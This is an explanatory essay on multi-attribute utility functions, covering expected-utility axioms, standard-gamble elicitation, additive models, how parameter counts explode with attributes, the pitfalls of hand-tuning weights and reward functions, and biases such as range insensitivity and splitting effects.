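# Why Hand-Tuned Utility Functions Are Unreliable, and How the Number of Parameters Makes Them Infeasible to Specify

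## What is a multi-attribute utility function, and what are its parameters?

In decision theory, a multi-attribute utility function is a rule that gives each possible result of a decision a single number, when the results differ in several ways that matter. For example, a traveller who cares about both journey length and the risk of delay could use one to compare a shorter flight with one that is less likely to be late. The function's parameters are the numbers that someone must set before it can produce a score. Analysts can derive them from the answers of the person whose preferences matter, which is called elicitation. They can also pick plausible values and adjust them until the resulting choices seem right, which is called hand-tuning.

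### Outcomes and lotteries

Suppose a traveller is choosing a flight and her employer pays for the ticket, so price does not matter to her. She still cares about four attributes, or ways in which outcomes can differ. Class has three levels (economy, premium economy, business), and so does the number of connections (two, one, none). Scheduled duration has five levels, from sixteen hours down to eight, and delay on arrival has five, from four hours down to none. An outcome combines one level of each attribute, such as a premium economy flight with one connection that is scheduled to take twelve hours and arrives an hour late. There are 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 possible outcomes.

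When she books, she knows the first three levels but not the delay. What she actually chooses is therefore a lottery, a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. An airline that arrives on time four days in five, and four hours late on the fifth, offers a lottery with two outcomes. To score it, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The sum is the expected utility:

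EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) · u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

In their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa say the whole reason for assigning utilities is that, once the numbers are appropriate, the best course of action is the one with the highest expected utility.

To be appropriate, the numbers must do more than put the outcomes in the right order, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The best outcome is being dry and unencumbered, the next best is being dry but carrying an umbrella, and the worst is getting wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Both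 sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, but the first favours taking the umbrella and the second favours leaving it.

Decision analysts therefore distinguish two kinds of function. A value function only ranks sure outcomes, so any transformation that keeps the order works equally well. A utility function also ranks lotteries, so the distances between its numbers matter too. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, notes that a value function is enough when nothing is uncertain or when the worst result of one option beats the best result of another. Otherwise, an analyst can build a value function first and then assess a one-dimensional utility function over value. *A decision analysis model for colorectal cancer screening* (2025) uses this method. Its value function weighs the information from a screening strategy against the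 logarithm of its cost, and the weight on information depends on how comfortable the procedure is. Another formula then converts value into utility to account for risk aversion.

In practice people blur the two. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, examined cancer trials that look for the best dose of a drug by trading its efficacy against its toxicity. They found that designers inconsistently call the function that makes this trade an objective, loss, gain, value or utility function. The names matter because some of these functions don't handle risk properly. For a given rate of toxicity, one common design treats a dose that certainly works in 75 per cent of patients as exactly as good as an even gamble between a dose that works in all of them and one that works in half. Clinicians can't change this by supplying different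 numbers, because the form of the function fixes the attitude to risk.

### When a utility function exists

Nothing guarantees that a person's preferences fit any utility function at all. In 1944 a mathematician and an economist, von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, set out conditions under which they do. Modern accounts usually give four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
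- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third result into both.

If her preferences meet all four, there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u.

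Philosophers and economists have argued over each of these axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who violates it can be led to lose money. If she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, she will trade A for B, then B for C, then pay a little to trade C for the A she started with. One objection to continuity is that it implies people would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars, which few people would say they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that completeness is open to doubt, because a person may not always be able to say which of two alternatives she prefers.

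The best-known counterexample is to independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais devised it in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing, many of the same people choose the 33 tickets. In each choice, 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so under independence they should make no difference, and without them the two choices are identical. No utility function reproduces both answers. If someone stands by both on reflection, no parameter values will fit their preferences, whether the values are set by tuning or by asking the person.

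For everyone else, continuity lets us measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who ranks Cardiff first as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1, then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This method is called the standard gamble.

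The method works the same way with several attributes, as Abbas explains. The traveller's worst outcome is economy with two connections, sixteen hours and a four-hour delay. Her best is business class, non-stop, eight hours and on time. An analyst describes an outcome in between and offers her a choice between having it for sure and a gamble between the best flight and the worst. The chance of the best flight that would make her indifferent is the outcome's utility. The method also shows why expected utility is the right thing to maximise. If we replace each outcome in a lottery with the gamble she finds equally good, the lottery reduces to a single gamble between the best flight and the worst. The chance of the best flight in that gamble equals the expected utility of the original lottery, and she will prefer whichever gamble makes the best flight more likely.

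The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention. In the holiday example, we could instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way up. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which lottery has the higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with temperature. At first people could say only that one body was warmer than another. Thermometers later gave numbers, though for a time there was no natural zero or unit. A utility of 0.62 therefore means nothing unless we know which outcomes were assigned 0 and 1, and we cannot compare one person's 0.62 with another's.

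### The additive form

With 225 outcomes, the traveller would face 223 standard gambles after fixing the best and the worst. Abbas calls direct assessment tedious when the outcomes are numerous, and few people would sit through it. The common shortcut is to score each attribute separately and add up the scores:

u(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i in outcome x. The single-attribute utility function uᵢ scores the levels of that attribute alone, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ sets how much the attribute contributes to the total, and the weights sum to 1 so that an outcome with the best level of every attribute scores 1. Adding the terms relies on an assumption about the traveller's preferences that can be false. The table gives invented numbers for her.

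| Attribute | Weight | Utility of each level |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.20 | economy 0; premium economy 0.6; business 1 |
| Connections | 0.25 | two 0; one 0.7; none 1 |
| Duration | 0.30 | 16 hours 0; 14 hours 0.2; 12 hours 0.5; 10 hours 0.8; 8 hours 1 |
| Delay | 0.25 | 4 hours 0; 2 hours 0.4; 1 hour 0.7; 30 minutes 0.9; none 1 |

The function has twelve parameters. Four are weights, and the other eight are points on the single-attribute functions, with one each for class and connections and three each for duration and delay. The ends of every scale don't need to be specified because they are 0 and 1 by definition. Only eleven of the twelve parameters are free choices, since the fourth weight follows from the other three.

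The flight in premium economy with one connection, twelve hours long and an hour late, then scores

0.20 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.12 + 0.175 + 0.15 + 0.175 = 0.62.

Each parameter also has a meaning in terms of gambles. The 0.5 for twelve hours means that, other things equal, she finds a twelve-hour journey as good as a coin toss between eight hours and sixteen. The 0.25 for connections means that she is indifferent between a non-stop flight that is as bad as possible in every other way and a 25 per cent chance of the best flight, with the worst flight otherwise. An analyst can also check the total by offering her the standard gamble for that flight, and she should name 62 per cent if the formula fits her.

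### Hand-tuning and elicitation

Suppose now that a colleague made up the table without asking her anything. He tries it on two tickets. Ticket A is economy, non-stop and ten hours long, with an even chance of arriving on time or two hours late. Ticket B is premium economy with one connection and takes twelve hours, with an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of arriving four hours late. A scores 0.665 and B scores 0.645. He is fairly sure she would take B, so he raises the weight of class to 0.25 and lowers the weight of duration to 0.25. B now scores 0.65 and A scores 0.625, which matches his guess, so he stops adjusting the weights.

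The colleague has hand-tuned the weights, keeping the new ones because the result looks right. In elicitation, he would keep a number because it follows from a preference that somebody has stated. If asked why duration has a weight of 0.25, he can only point to the ranking of A and B, which other weights would also have produced. For example, B would still have ranked above A if he had taken the 0.05 from connections and left duration unchanged.

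The weights and single-attribute functions can also be elicited without gambles. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) used stakeholder interviews, with the swing method for the weights and bisection for the single-attribute functions. In the swing method, the respondent imagines an option that is at its worst level on every attribute, says which attribute she would most like to raise to its best level, and then rates the other improvements relative to that one. If the traveller gives duration 100 points, connections and delay 83 each, and class 67, dividing by the total of 333 gives almost exactly the weights in the table. In bisection, the respondent names the level that lies halfway in value between two others. Because neither method asks about probabilities, the answers define a value function but don't show her attitude to risk.

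Dose-finding trials provide a case that involves both tuning and elicitation. According to Hall and colleagues, many authors treat the function as part of the statistical design, tune its components until simulated trials perform well, and consult clinicians less formally. The group was planning a trial of four doses for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells. It began with curves through three points that the clinicians had supplied, each curve joining combinations of efficacy and toxicity that were supposed to be equally good. In simulation, the design tended to get stuck at low doses. The known remedy is steeper curves, which are associated with better simulated performance. But when the statisticians asked the clinicians to compare combinations on the same curve, the clinicians strongly preferred one end of the original curves and the opposite end of steep curves from an alternative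 design. Someone tuning by simulation would have had every reason to stop at the steep curves. The original curves were also wrong between and beyond the elicited points, but asking the clinicians to compare combinations gave the statisticians a way to find the error.

Machine learning engineers nonetheless commonly hand-tune the reward functions they use to train agents. A reward function scores each step of an agent's behaviour, and the sum of those scores over a whole run acts as the agent's utility function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained in correspondence how they had designed their reward functions. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum, then changed the weights or attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026)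 still describes trial and error as the approach of most practitioners.

Hand-tuning is appealing partly because typing in a dozen numbers takes minutes, while a proper interview takes hours and needs an analyst who knows how to conduct one. The interview also needs a respondent with the standing to answer and the patience to consider a non-stop flight that is terrible in every other way, and many projects have no such person. A hand-tuned function also ranks all 225 flights from the first guess, so the engineer can immediately start correcting whatever looks odd.

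## How fast does the work grow as attributes and parameters are added?

The traveller's colleague could fill in his table in minutes because he assumed that utilities add up, and because she cares about only four things. If he assumed nothing, he would have to set 223 utilities, one for every possible flight except the best and the worst. In general, if attribute i has sᵢ levels, the count is

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ − 2.

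Each new attribute multiplies the number of possible flights by its number of levels. Suppose the traveller also cares about departure time, which can be night, early morning or daytime. There are now 675 possible flights and 673 utilities to set, 450 more than before. In the additive table, the same change adds two numbers, a weight and a score for the middle level.

Ten attributes with five levels each produce 9,765,625 possible outcomes. A respondent who answered one standard gamble a minute, without rest, would need about 18.6 years to cover them all. Real problems can be much larger. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) worked on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes, with two to nine levels each. It has 61,917,364,224 configurations, which would take nearly 118,000 years at the same rate. They needed only 378 parameters because they assumed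 that utility is a sum of terms that each depend on at most five attributes.

### Questions, checks and combinations

Eliciting parameters also requires asking questions and comparing the answers with each other, and tuning parameters requires trying out combinations of them. The numbers of questions, comparisons and combinations grow at different rates. In the table below, every attribute has five levels. The last four columns are for an additive function, and the final column allows nine candidate values for each weight.

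| Attributes | Utilities to set if nothing is assumed | Additive parameters | Yes-or-no questions to elicit them | Pairwise trade-offs | Combinations of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 623 | 16 | 112 | 6 | 6,561 |
| 8 | 390,623 | 32 | 224 | 28 | 43,046,721 |
| 10 | 9,765,623 | 40 | 280 | 45 | 3,486,784,401 |

Each parameter takes several questions because few people can name the probability that would make them indifferent. An analyst can instead offer the gamble at 50 per cent, see whether the respondent takes it, and keep halving the range of possible probabilities. Seven answers narrow that range to less than one percentage point. The traveller's twelve additive parameters would therefore take 84 answers, and the 223 utilities of the full table would take 1,561.

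*The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports that people recruited online made as many as 30 choices between described options with only a limited loss of quality. The researchers asked for no more than 30, so the limit may be higher. At 30 answers a sitting, the traveller would need three sittings for the additive function and 53 for the full table.

The number of consistency checks grows with the square of the number of attributes. A set of n attributes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and for each pair a respondent can say how much more one improvement is worth than the other. Only n − 1 of these trade-offs are needed to set the weights, and the rest serve as checks. For example, if the traveller says that duration counts 1.2 times as much as connections, and connections 1.25 times as much as class, then duration should count 1.5 times as much as class. If she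 says it counts twice as much, at least one of her answers is wrong. There are three such checks with four attributes and 36 with ten.

Some methods include a check that takes less work. Drużdżel, in *Multi-attribute Utility Functions*, points out that assessing every weight by a standard gamble gives one more equation than the analyst needs, because the weights in an additive function must also sum to 1. If the traveller's four answers sum to 1.3, either she has made a mistake or the additive form doesn't fit her preferences. Hand-tuning has no equivalent check, because any four weights the colleague types in imply ratios that are consistent with each other.

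### Searching by trial

The colleague would have to try every combination of weights on a grid to be sure of finding the best one. With nine candidate values each, four weights have 6,561 combinations and eight have 43,046,721. If each trial takes three minutes, searching four weights takes just under two weeks and searching eight takes about 245 years. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues give three minutes as the shortest time for training one deep-learning agent on a small task. They judged even a nine-value grid for four numbers infeasible with such agents.

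Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any ranking, so the colleague can fix one weight and vary the other seven, which shortens the search from 245 years to 27. Engineers who train agents can't always do the same, because one widely used learning algorithm is particularly sensitive to the overall scale of the reward (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024, *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*). A thousand computers could search the full eight-weight grid in three months, but they would need about 1,600 years if four more weights were added.

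In practice people adjust one weight at a time. They hold seven of the eight fixed, try nine values of the other, keep the best and go on to the next. A full pass takes 72 trials, or under four hours. This is reliable if the best value of each weight doesn't depend on the others. If it does, the parameters interact, and a value that was right early in the pass can be wrong by the end.

The weights of a utility function nearly always interact, because the ranking depends on their relative sizes. For the two tickets the colleague compared, with his original weights for connections, duration and delay, B overtakes A once the weight of class exceeds 0.233. If he sets class to 0.25 and then raises connections from 0.25 to 0.35 to correct some other ranking, the threshold for class rises to 0.283 and A is ahead again.

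He could make another pass, and sometimes a few passes are enough. But he can also get stuck at a combination that no single change improves. For example, an engineer might be tuning a delivery robot's reward function, which includes a fixed penalty for using energy. When the weights on speed and safety are both low, the robot saves energy by moving slowly and makes 50 deliveries a day. If she raises only the speed weight, it crashes often and makes 20. If she raises only the safety weight, it hardly leaves the depot and makes 10. Raising both would give 90, but if she changes one weight at a time and keeps only improvements, she will stay at 50.

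The numbers in that example are invented, but Dierkes and colleagues measured a related effect in a simulated lunar lander. They paired one reward weight with one setting of the learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents at each of the 10,000 combinations. The best weight on distance from the landing platform depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, the best weight on velocity less so, and the best weight on tilting hardly at all. In some cases, a sharp boundary separated weights that worked from weights that failed. The experiment never varied two reward weights together, so it is evidence that weights interact with the learning algorithm, but weaker evidence of how they interact with each other.

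The same researchers also showed that a good search can use far less computation than a grid. Their optimiser trains many candidates briefly and gives longer runs only to the promising ones. For a simulated robot arm that wipes dirt off a table, it searched seven reward weights and seven algorithm settings at once. A grid with nine values for each of those fourteen numbers would have about 23 trillion points, but the optimiser used no more computation than 80 full training runs. It raised the median score from 101 with the default values to 136, out of a maximum of 142. Most of that gain came from the algorithm's settings, as tuning them alone raised the score to 132. The weights mattered more for a simulated walking robot. Under one learning algorithm, tuning only the weights raised the median score from 3,273 to 5,284, tuning only the settings raised it to 4,881, and tuning both raised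 it to 6,033.

So finding weights that work well takes far fewer trials than the size of the grid suggests. However, in these searches a computer could score every trial by the dirt wiped or the distance walked, both of which could be measured independently of the reward weights. The traveller's colleague has no such measure of a good flight, because the utility function is supposed to provide it. Somebody has to judge the rankings after each trial.

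### How many attributes a person can weigh

In 1978 the marketing researchers Paul Green and V. Srinivasan advised survey designers to describe a product by at most five or six attributes. The advice was for conjoint analysis, in which people rate or choose between invented products and an analyst infers from their answers how much each attribute counts. They worried that respondents with more to read would simplify the task by ignoring the less important attributes. The number was practical advice for this kind of survey, although people often repeat it as if it were a limit on human judgement.

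Later experiments suggest it is too strict. *A Comparison of Conjoint Methods* (Pullman, Dodson and Moore, 1999) tested several survey methods on a problem with many attributes. Showing people complete descriptions gave the best predictions of their choices, ahead of a model that used only the eight attributes each person had called most important. People did badly at stating those importances themselves, which is close to what a hand-tuner does.

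*Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) tested the limit by adding extra attributes to descriptions that always contained the same four. The researchers chose extras that told respondents nothing about those four, so any change in the answers would come from the longer list. In one study, people chose between candidates for the US Senate. With no extras, sharing a candidate's party made respondents 19.8 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate. The researchers added up to 35 trivial facts, such as the name of a famous relative, and the effect never fell below about 14.7 points.

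When the extra attributes mattered to people, the decline was steeper. In the second study, respondents chose between hotel rooms, and the extras were details such as pillow material. An ocean view raised a room's chance of selection by 17.5 points with no extras and by 8.2 points with eighteen. Some of that drop would occur even if respondents were perfectly attentive, because the view determines fewer choices when the rooms also differ in other ways people care about. But respondents' ratings of individual rooms showed much the same pattern, so part of the drop is probably due to a loss of attention. Utility functions resemble the hotel study more than the Senate study, since their attributes are chosen because they matter.

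These respondents could consider attributes one by one and still give sensible answers. Working out how several attributes affect each other is much harder. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), psychologists asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on all the others. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The psychologists concluded that people can process about four interacting variables at most.

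That limit matters for utility functions that allow interactions. One common type, the multilinear form, has a scaling constant for every combination of attributes, or 2ⁿ − 1 constants. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) calls assessing them "quite daunting". With ten attributes there are 1,023 constants, and 638 of them concern five or more attributes. An analyst could still derive those from standard gambles, but someone who sets them by hand has to judge directly how five or more attributes combine. People in the graph experiment could only guess at problems of that sort.

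In the program DEXi, the user fills in a table without a formula, grading every combination of levels one row at a time. The tables only grade sure outcomes, so each row takes less judgment than a standard gamble. Even so, DEXi's *Combinatorial Explosion* describes tables of up to 25 rows as usually quite easy to define, about 100 as already quite difficult, and more than 500 as extremely hard if not impossible. The program warns users before it creates a table of 200 rows or more, and refuses to create one with more than 1,000. The developers base these thresholds on their own experience and give no experiment to support them.

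The flight table, at 225 rows, would trigger the warning. DEXi's advice is to combine no more than three attributes in one table and to arrange the tables in a tree. The traveller could combine class and connections into a grade for comfort (9 rows), duration and delay into a grade for time (25 rows), and then the two grades into an overall verdict. If each grade has five levels, the last table also has 25 rows. She would fill in 59 rows instead of 225, and no table would exceed the easy size. However, she would have to treat all flights with the same two grades as equally good, even if their details differ.

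### What "infeasible" means

Specifying a whole utility function is infeasible, in the sense used here, when it would take more answers or trials than people and computers could supply in the time available. Whether it is infeasible depends on the function's form. For ten attributes with five levels each, a table of 9,765,623 separate utilities is infeasible to specify, but an additive function has only forty parameters, which a patient respondent could supply in a few sittings.

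People can still make good decisions without a complete utility function. If the traveller only has to choose between tickets A and B, she needs four utilities rather than 223, because the two tickets have four possible outcomes between them. She could assess those with four standard gambles, or simply say which ticket she prefers. A complete function matters when it has to rank options nobody has listed yet, as in a program that books flights for her.

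Even then, many of the parameters may never affect the choice. Braziunas and Boutilier tested this on their car-rental problem with simulated customers. Their program chose each yes-or-no question by how much the answer was likely to improve its recommendation. After 50 questions, far fewer than the 378 parameters, it had at least halved the utility lost through imperfect recommendations.

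## Why do people misjudge the numbers when they set them directly?

The question "how important is this attribute?" has no definite answer, but people answer it readily, and the numbers they give are often wrong for the function that uses them. When the traveller's colleague made up her table, he probably thought the weights were the easy part, since he only had to decide how important each attribute was to her.

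### What a weight measures

Because each attribute's score runs from 0 to 1, its weight is the utility a person gains when that attribute goes from its worst level to its best while the others stay the same. Decision analysts call this change a swing. If the worst or best level changes, so does the size of the swing, and the weight has to be adjusted.

Suppose a graduate is comparing job offers with salaries from $40,000 to $50,000 and annual holiday from 10 to 20 days. She values each day of holiday at $500, whatever the salary and however many days she already has. The ten-day range in holiday is then worth $5,000 to her, half as much as the $10,000 range in salary, so salary should have a weight of 2/3 and holiday 1/3.

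Now another offer arrives, at $60,000. This doubles the range of salaries, so the swing in salary is worth four times the swing in holiday. The weights should become 4/5 for salary and 1/5 for holiday, although she still values a day of holiday at $500.

The table shows what happens to two of the earlier offers. Offer A pays $50,000 with 10 days of holiday, and offer B pays $44,000 with 20 days. She prefers A because it pays $6,000 more and B's 10 extra days are worth only $5,000 to her.

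| Salary range | Weights (salary, holiday) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 to $50,000 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| $40,000 to $60,000 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| $40,000 to $60,000 | 2/3, 1/3 (unchanged) | 0.333 | 0.467 |

If she keeps her old weights after the range doubles, B ranks first because ten days of holiday now count for as much as $10,000, twice what they are worth to her.

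Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule. If the swing in one attribute becomes T times as large in utility, and its old weight was w, the new weight should be

w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

and the other weights shrink in proportion to make room. With T = 2 and w = 2/3, this gives 4/5. The rule also works in the other direction. If every offer paid within $100 of the others, salary would deserve a weight of about 2 per cent, even though money would matter to the graduate as much as ever.

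### Whether people adjust for the range

*Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) describes how analysts in the early 1970s commonly asked decision makers to assign an importance weight to each attribute. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people who assign such weights allow for each attribute's range. They asked 24 psychology students to evaluate five apartments and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students then repeated both tasks after the researchers had changed the range of one attribute. For example, the apartment with the most break-ins now had 15 a year instead of 20. The researchers told the students to take ranges into account.

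Twenty students followed the procedure and produced 40 revised weights. Nineteen of these moved in the right direction, sixteen in the wrong direction, and five stayed the same. Only one of the 40 was correct. However, most of the required changes were between 0.01 and 0.05, so random variation between attempts could have hidden a real adjustment.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with a much larger change and only two attributes. They told 69 students that, for a certain buyer, a car's fuel economy counted twice as much as how heavy it was. Then they doubled the miles per gallon of every car and asked what the weights should be now. As with the graduate's salary, the correct weights are 4/5 and 1/5, with the larger one on fuel economy. Of the 34 students in one group, 24 said that the weights should not change, and five gave the right answer. The remaining students were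 told that the weights should change and were asked in which direction. Fourteen chose the wrong direction and seven the right one, but the researchers suspected that their wording had confused this group, so the first group's answers are stronger evidence.

Later experiments measured how far people adjust their weights when the range changes, using an index where 1 means as much as the theory requires and 0 means no change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too little adjustment with both methods they tested. Monat (2009), who collected the published figures in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their average index as 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, also compared methods, using job offers with starting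 salaries from $25,000 to $35,000. Some respondents saw holidays of 10 to 20 days and others saw 5 to 25. One method was to rate importance directly, which is the closest of all the methods in these experiments to what the traveller's colleague does. With that method, doubling the range of holidays barely changed people's weights, and the index was 0.12.

People make similar errors even when the question doesn't use the word "importance". *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a survey about car safety devices in which people offered only 20 per cent more, on average, for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If someone would pay $120 for the first device and $100 for the second, she values each reduction of 1 in 100,000 at $10 in one case and $25 in the other. An analyst applying her answers to a different amount of risk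 would not know which figure to use. Baron suggests that all these errors could be understood as "tendencies to give the same answer regardless of the question".

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt offered a more charitable explanation. People can rank attributes by importance without seeing any options, so they may already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the actual options cover a narrower or wider range. If so, an analyst could keep the weights and change the scales instead, as Monat recommends. Under his approach, the graduate would use her experience and hopes to decide which salary scores 0 and which scores 10, then keep those endpoints fixed whatever offers she gets.

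To show the danger of doing otherwise, he gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins with a total of 7, against 3 for the most expensive, even though it saves only $200 and is worse on the other three criteria.

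Monat's solution works only if the endpoints people choose for the scale match the range they had in mind when they gave the weight. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested something close to this, and found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights they gave for other ranges. Monat also overstates the evidence when he says that every published study shows the bias. He counts experiments from 1991 by Jane Beattie and Baron, in which people rated whole options. But Baron himself reports that when the ranges changed, the amount of one attribute people would give up for another mostly stayed the same, as consistent preferences require.

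### Splitting an attribute

People also give an attribute more weight when it is split into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people value trees, diagrams that break broad objectives into specific attributes. Every tree had the same three objectives, but the number of attributes beneath them varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to an objective when the tree showed it in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, although the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

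Weber and colleagues thought the details make an objective more noticeable and easier to recall. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people first give every attribute the same weight, then adjust towards what they really think but stop too soon.

The traveller's table shows how this could work. Suppose the right weight for duration is 0.30 and her colleague always moves halfway from equal weights to the right ones. With four attributes, he starts duration at 0.25 and ends at 0.275. If he splits duration into time in the air and time in airports, he has five attributes starting at 0.20 each, so the two parts of duration start at a total of 0.40 and end at 0.35. Splitting duration in two therefore raises its final weight by more than a quarter.

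It is less certain how often splitting an attribute raises its total weight for any one person. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that the early evidence consists of averages over large groups, and that averages tend towards equal weights even when individuals' weights are far from equal. For example, if one person gives two attributes 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 for each. Splitting an attribute can therefore change the average even though few people in the group behave like the average. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an attribute raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others. The researchers explain this by proposing that people's numbers mostly reflect the order in which they rank the attributes,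 and only partly how much more they care about one than another. So an analyst can't correct an individual's weights by subtracting a standard amount from every attribute that has been split. It is safer to ask for the weights twice, with the attribute whole and then in parts, and compare the totals.

### How the form of the answer changes the weights

Suppose the graduate sees offer A, at $50,000 with 10 days, next to an offer with 20 days and the salary left blank. She must fill in the salary that makes the two equally good, and she writes $45,000. Psychologists call this task matching. If she later chooses between A and the offer she completed, she should be indifferent. In a large group of people who each matched their own pair, about half should choose the offer they completed.

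In practice, people tend to choose the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic established this result, known as the prominence effect, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). If salary matters most to the graduate, she will tend to choose A, as if she gave salary more weight when choosing than when matching. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the result to other tasks. When people said how strongly they preferred one option, they favoured the most important attribute about as much as they did when choosing. When they named an amount of money equal in value to an option, their answers were closer to those from matching. Ratings fell in between.

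One explanation, from *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999), is that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they need to tell options apart than when they need to make them equal. This is called the prominence effect. The traveller's colleague does both kinds of task when he tunes the weights by hand. He types in weights as if he were rating importance, then checks them against what he thinks she would choose. If the two disagree, the cause may be the prominence effect rather than a mistake in either.

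The unit people answer in also affects how they weigh information. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports an experiment where people predicted the 1987 market value of twelve companies. They knew each company's 1986 market value in dollars and its rank by profits. Half predicted the value in dollars, and half predicted the company's rank. The 1986 dollar figure had twice as much influence on the people who answered in dollars as on those who answered with a rank.

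The same thing happens with preferences. In another experiment that Tversky describes, people considered two bets, an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and a 1/9 chance of winning $40. When asked to choose, 71 per cent took the safer bet, but 67 per cent put a higher price on the riskier one when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each. Tversky attributes this to people paying more attention to the dollars in a bet when they answer in dollars. Two results support this explanation. The reversals became almost half as common when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners. The reversals were just as common when there was no risk and people compared a smaller sum soon with a larger one several years later.

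Baron found a similar discrepancy when he asked 53 people about shopping trips. He asked how much more they would pay for a compact-disc player to save an hour's travel, and how much longer they would travel to get $20 off. The first answers implied that an hour was worth about $16, and the second about $40. When the purchase was a television at three times the price, the figures were about $29 and $76. The implied value of an hour therefore varied almost fivefold, depending on the price of the item and whether people answered in dollars or time.

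When methods disagree like this, there is no independent measurement of a person's true weights to show which is right. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) therefore had to judge methods indirectly in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. They asked 200 people to weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods: judging ratios of importance, swing weighting, trade-off questions, and pricing each attribute in money. They then checked whether each method was consistent with itself, agreed with the other three, and agreed with weights from outside the experiment. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, people who always rate everything as equally important are perfectly consistent, even if their weights disagree with those from other methods.

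### Curves that depend on the gamble

The other parameters of an additive function are the points on its single-attribute functions, such as the 0.5 that the traveller's colleague gave to a twelve-hour journey. An analyst can find such a point with a probability-equivalent question, such as the standard gamble, in which the traveller names the probability that would make her indifferent. In a certainty-equivalent question, the analyst instead fixes the gamble, say at even chances of eight and sixteen hours, and the traveller names the certain duration that she would find just as good. If she maximises expected utility, both questions give the same curve.

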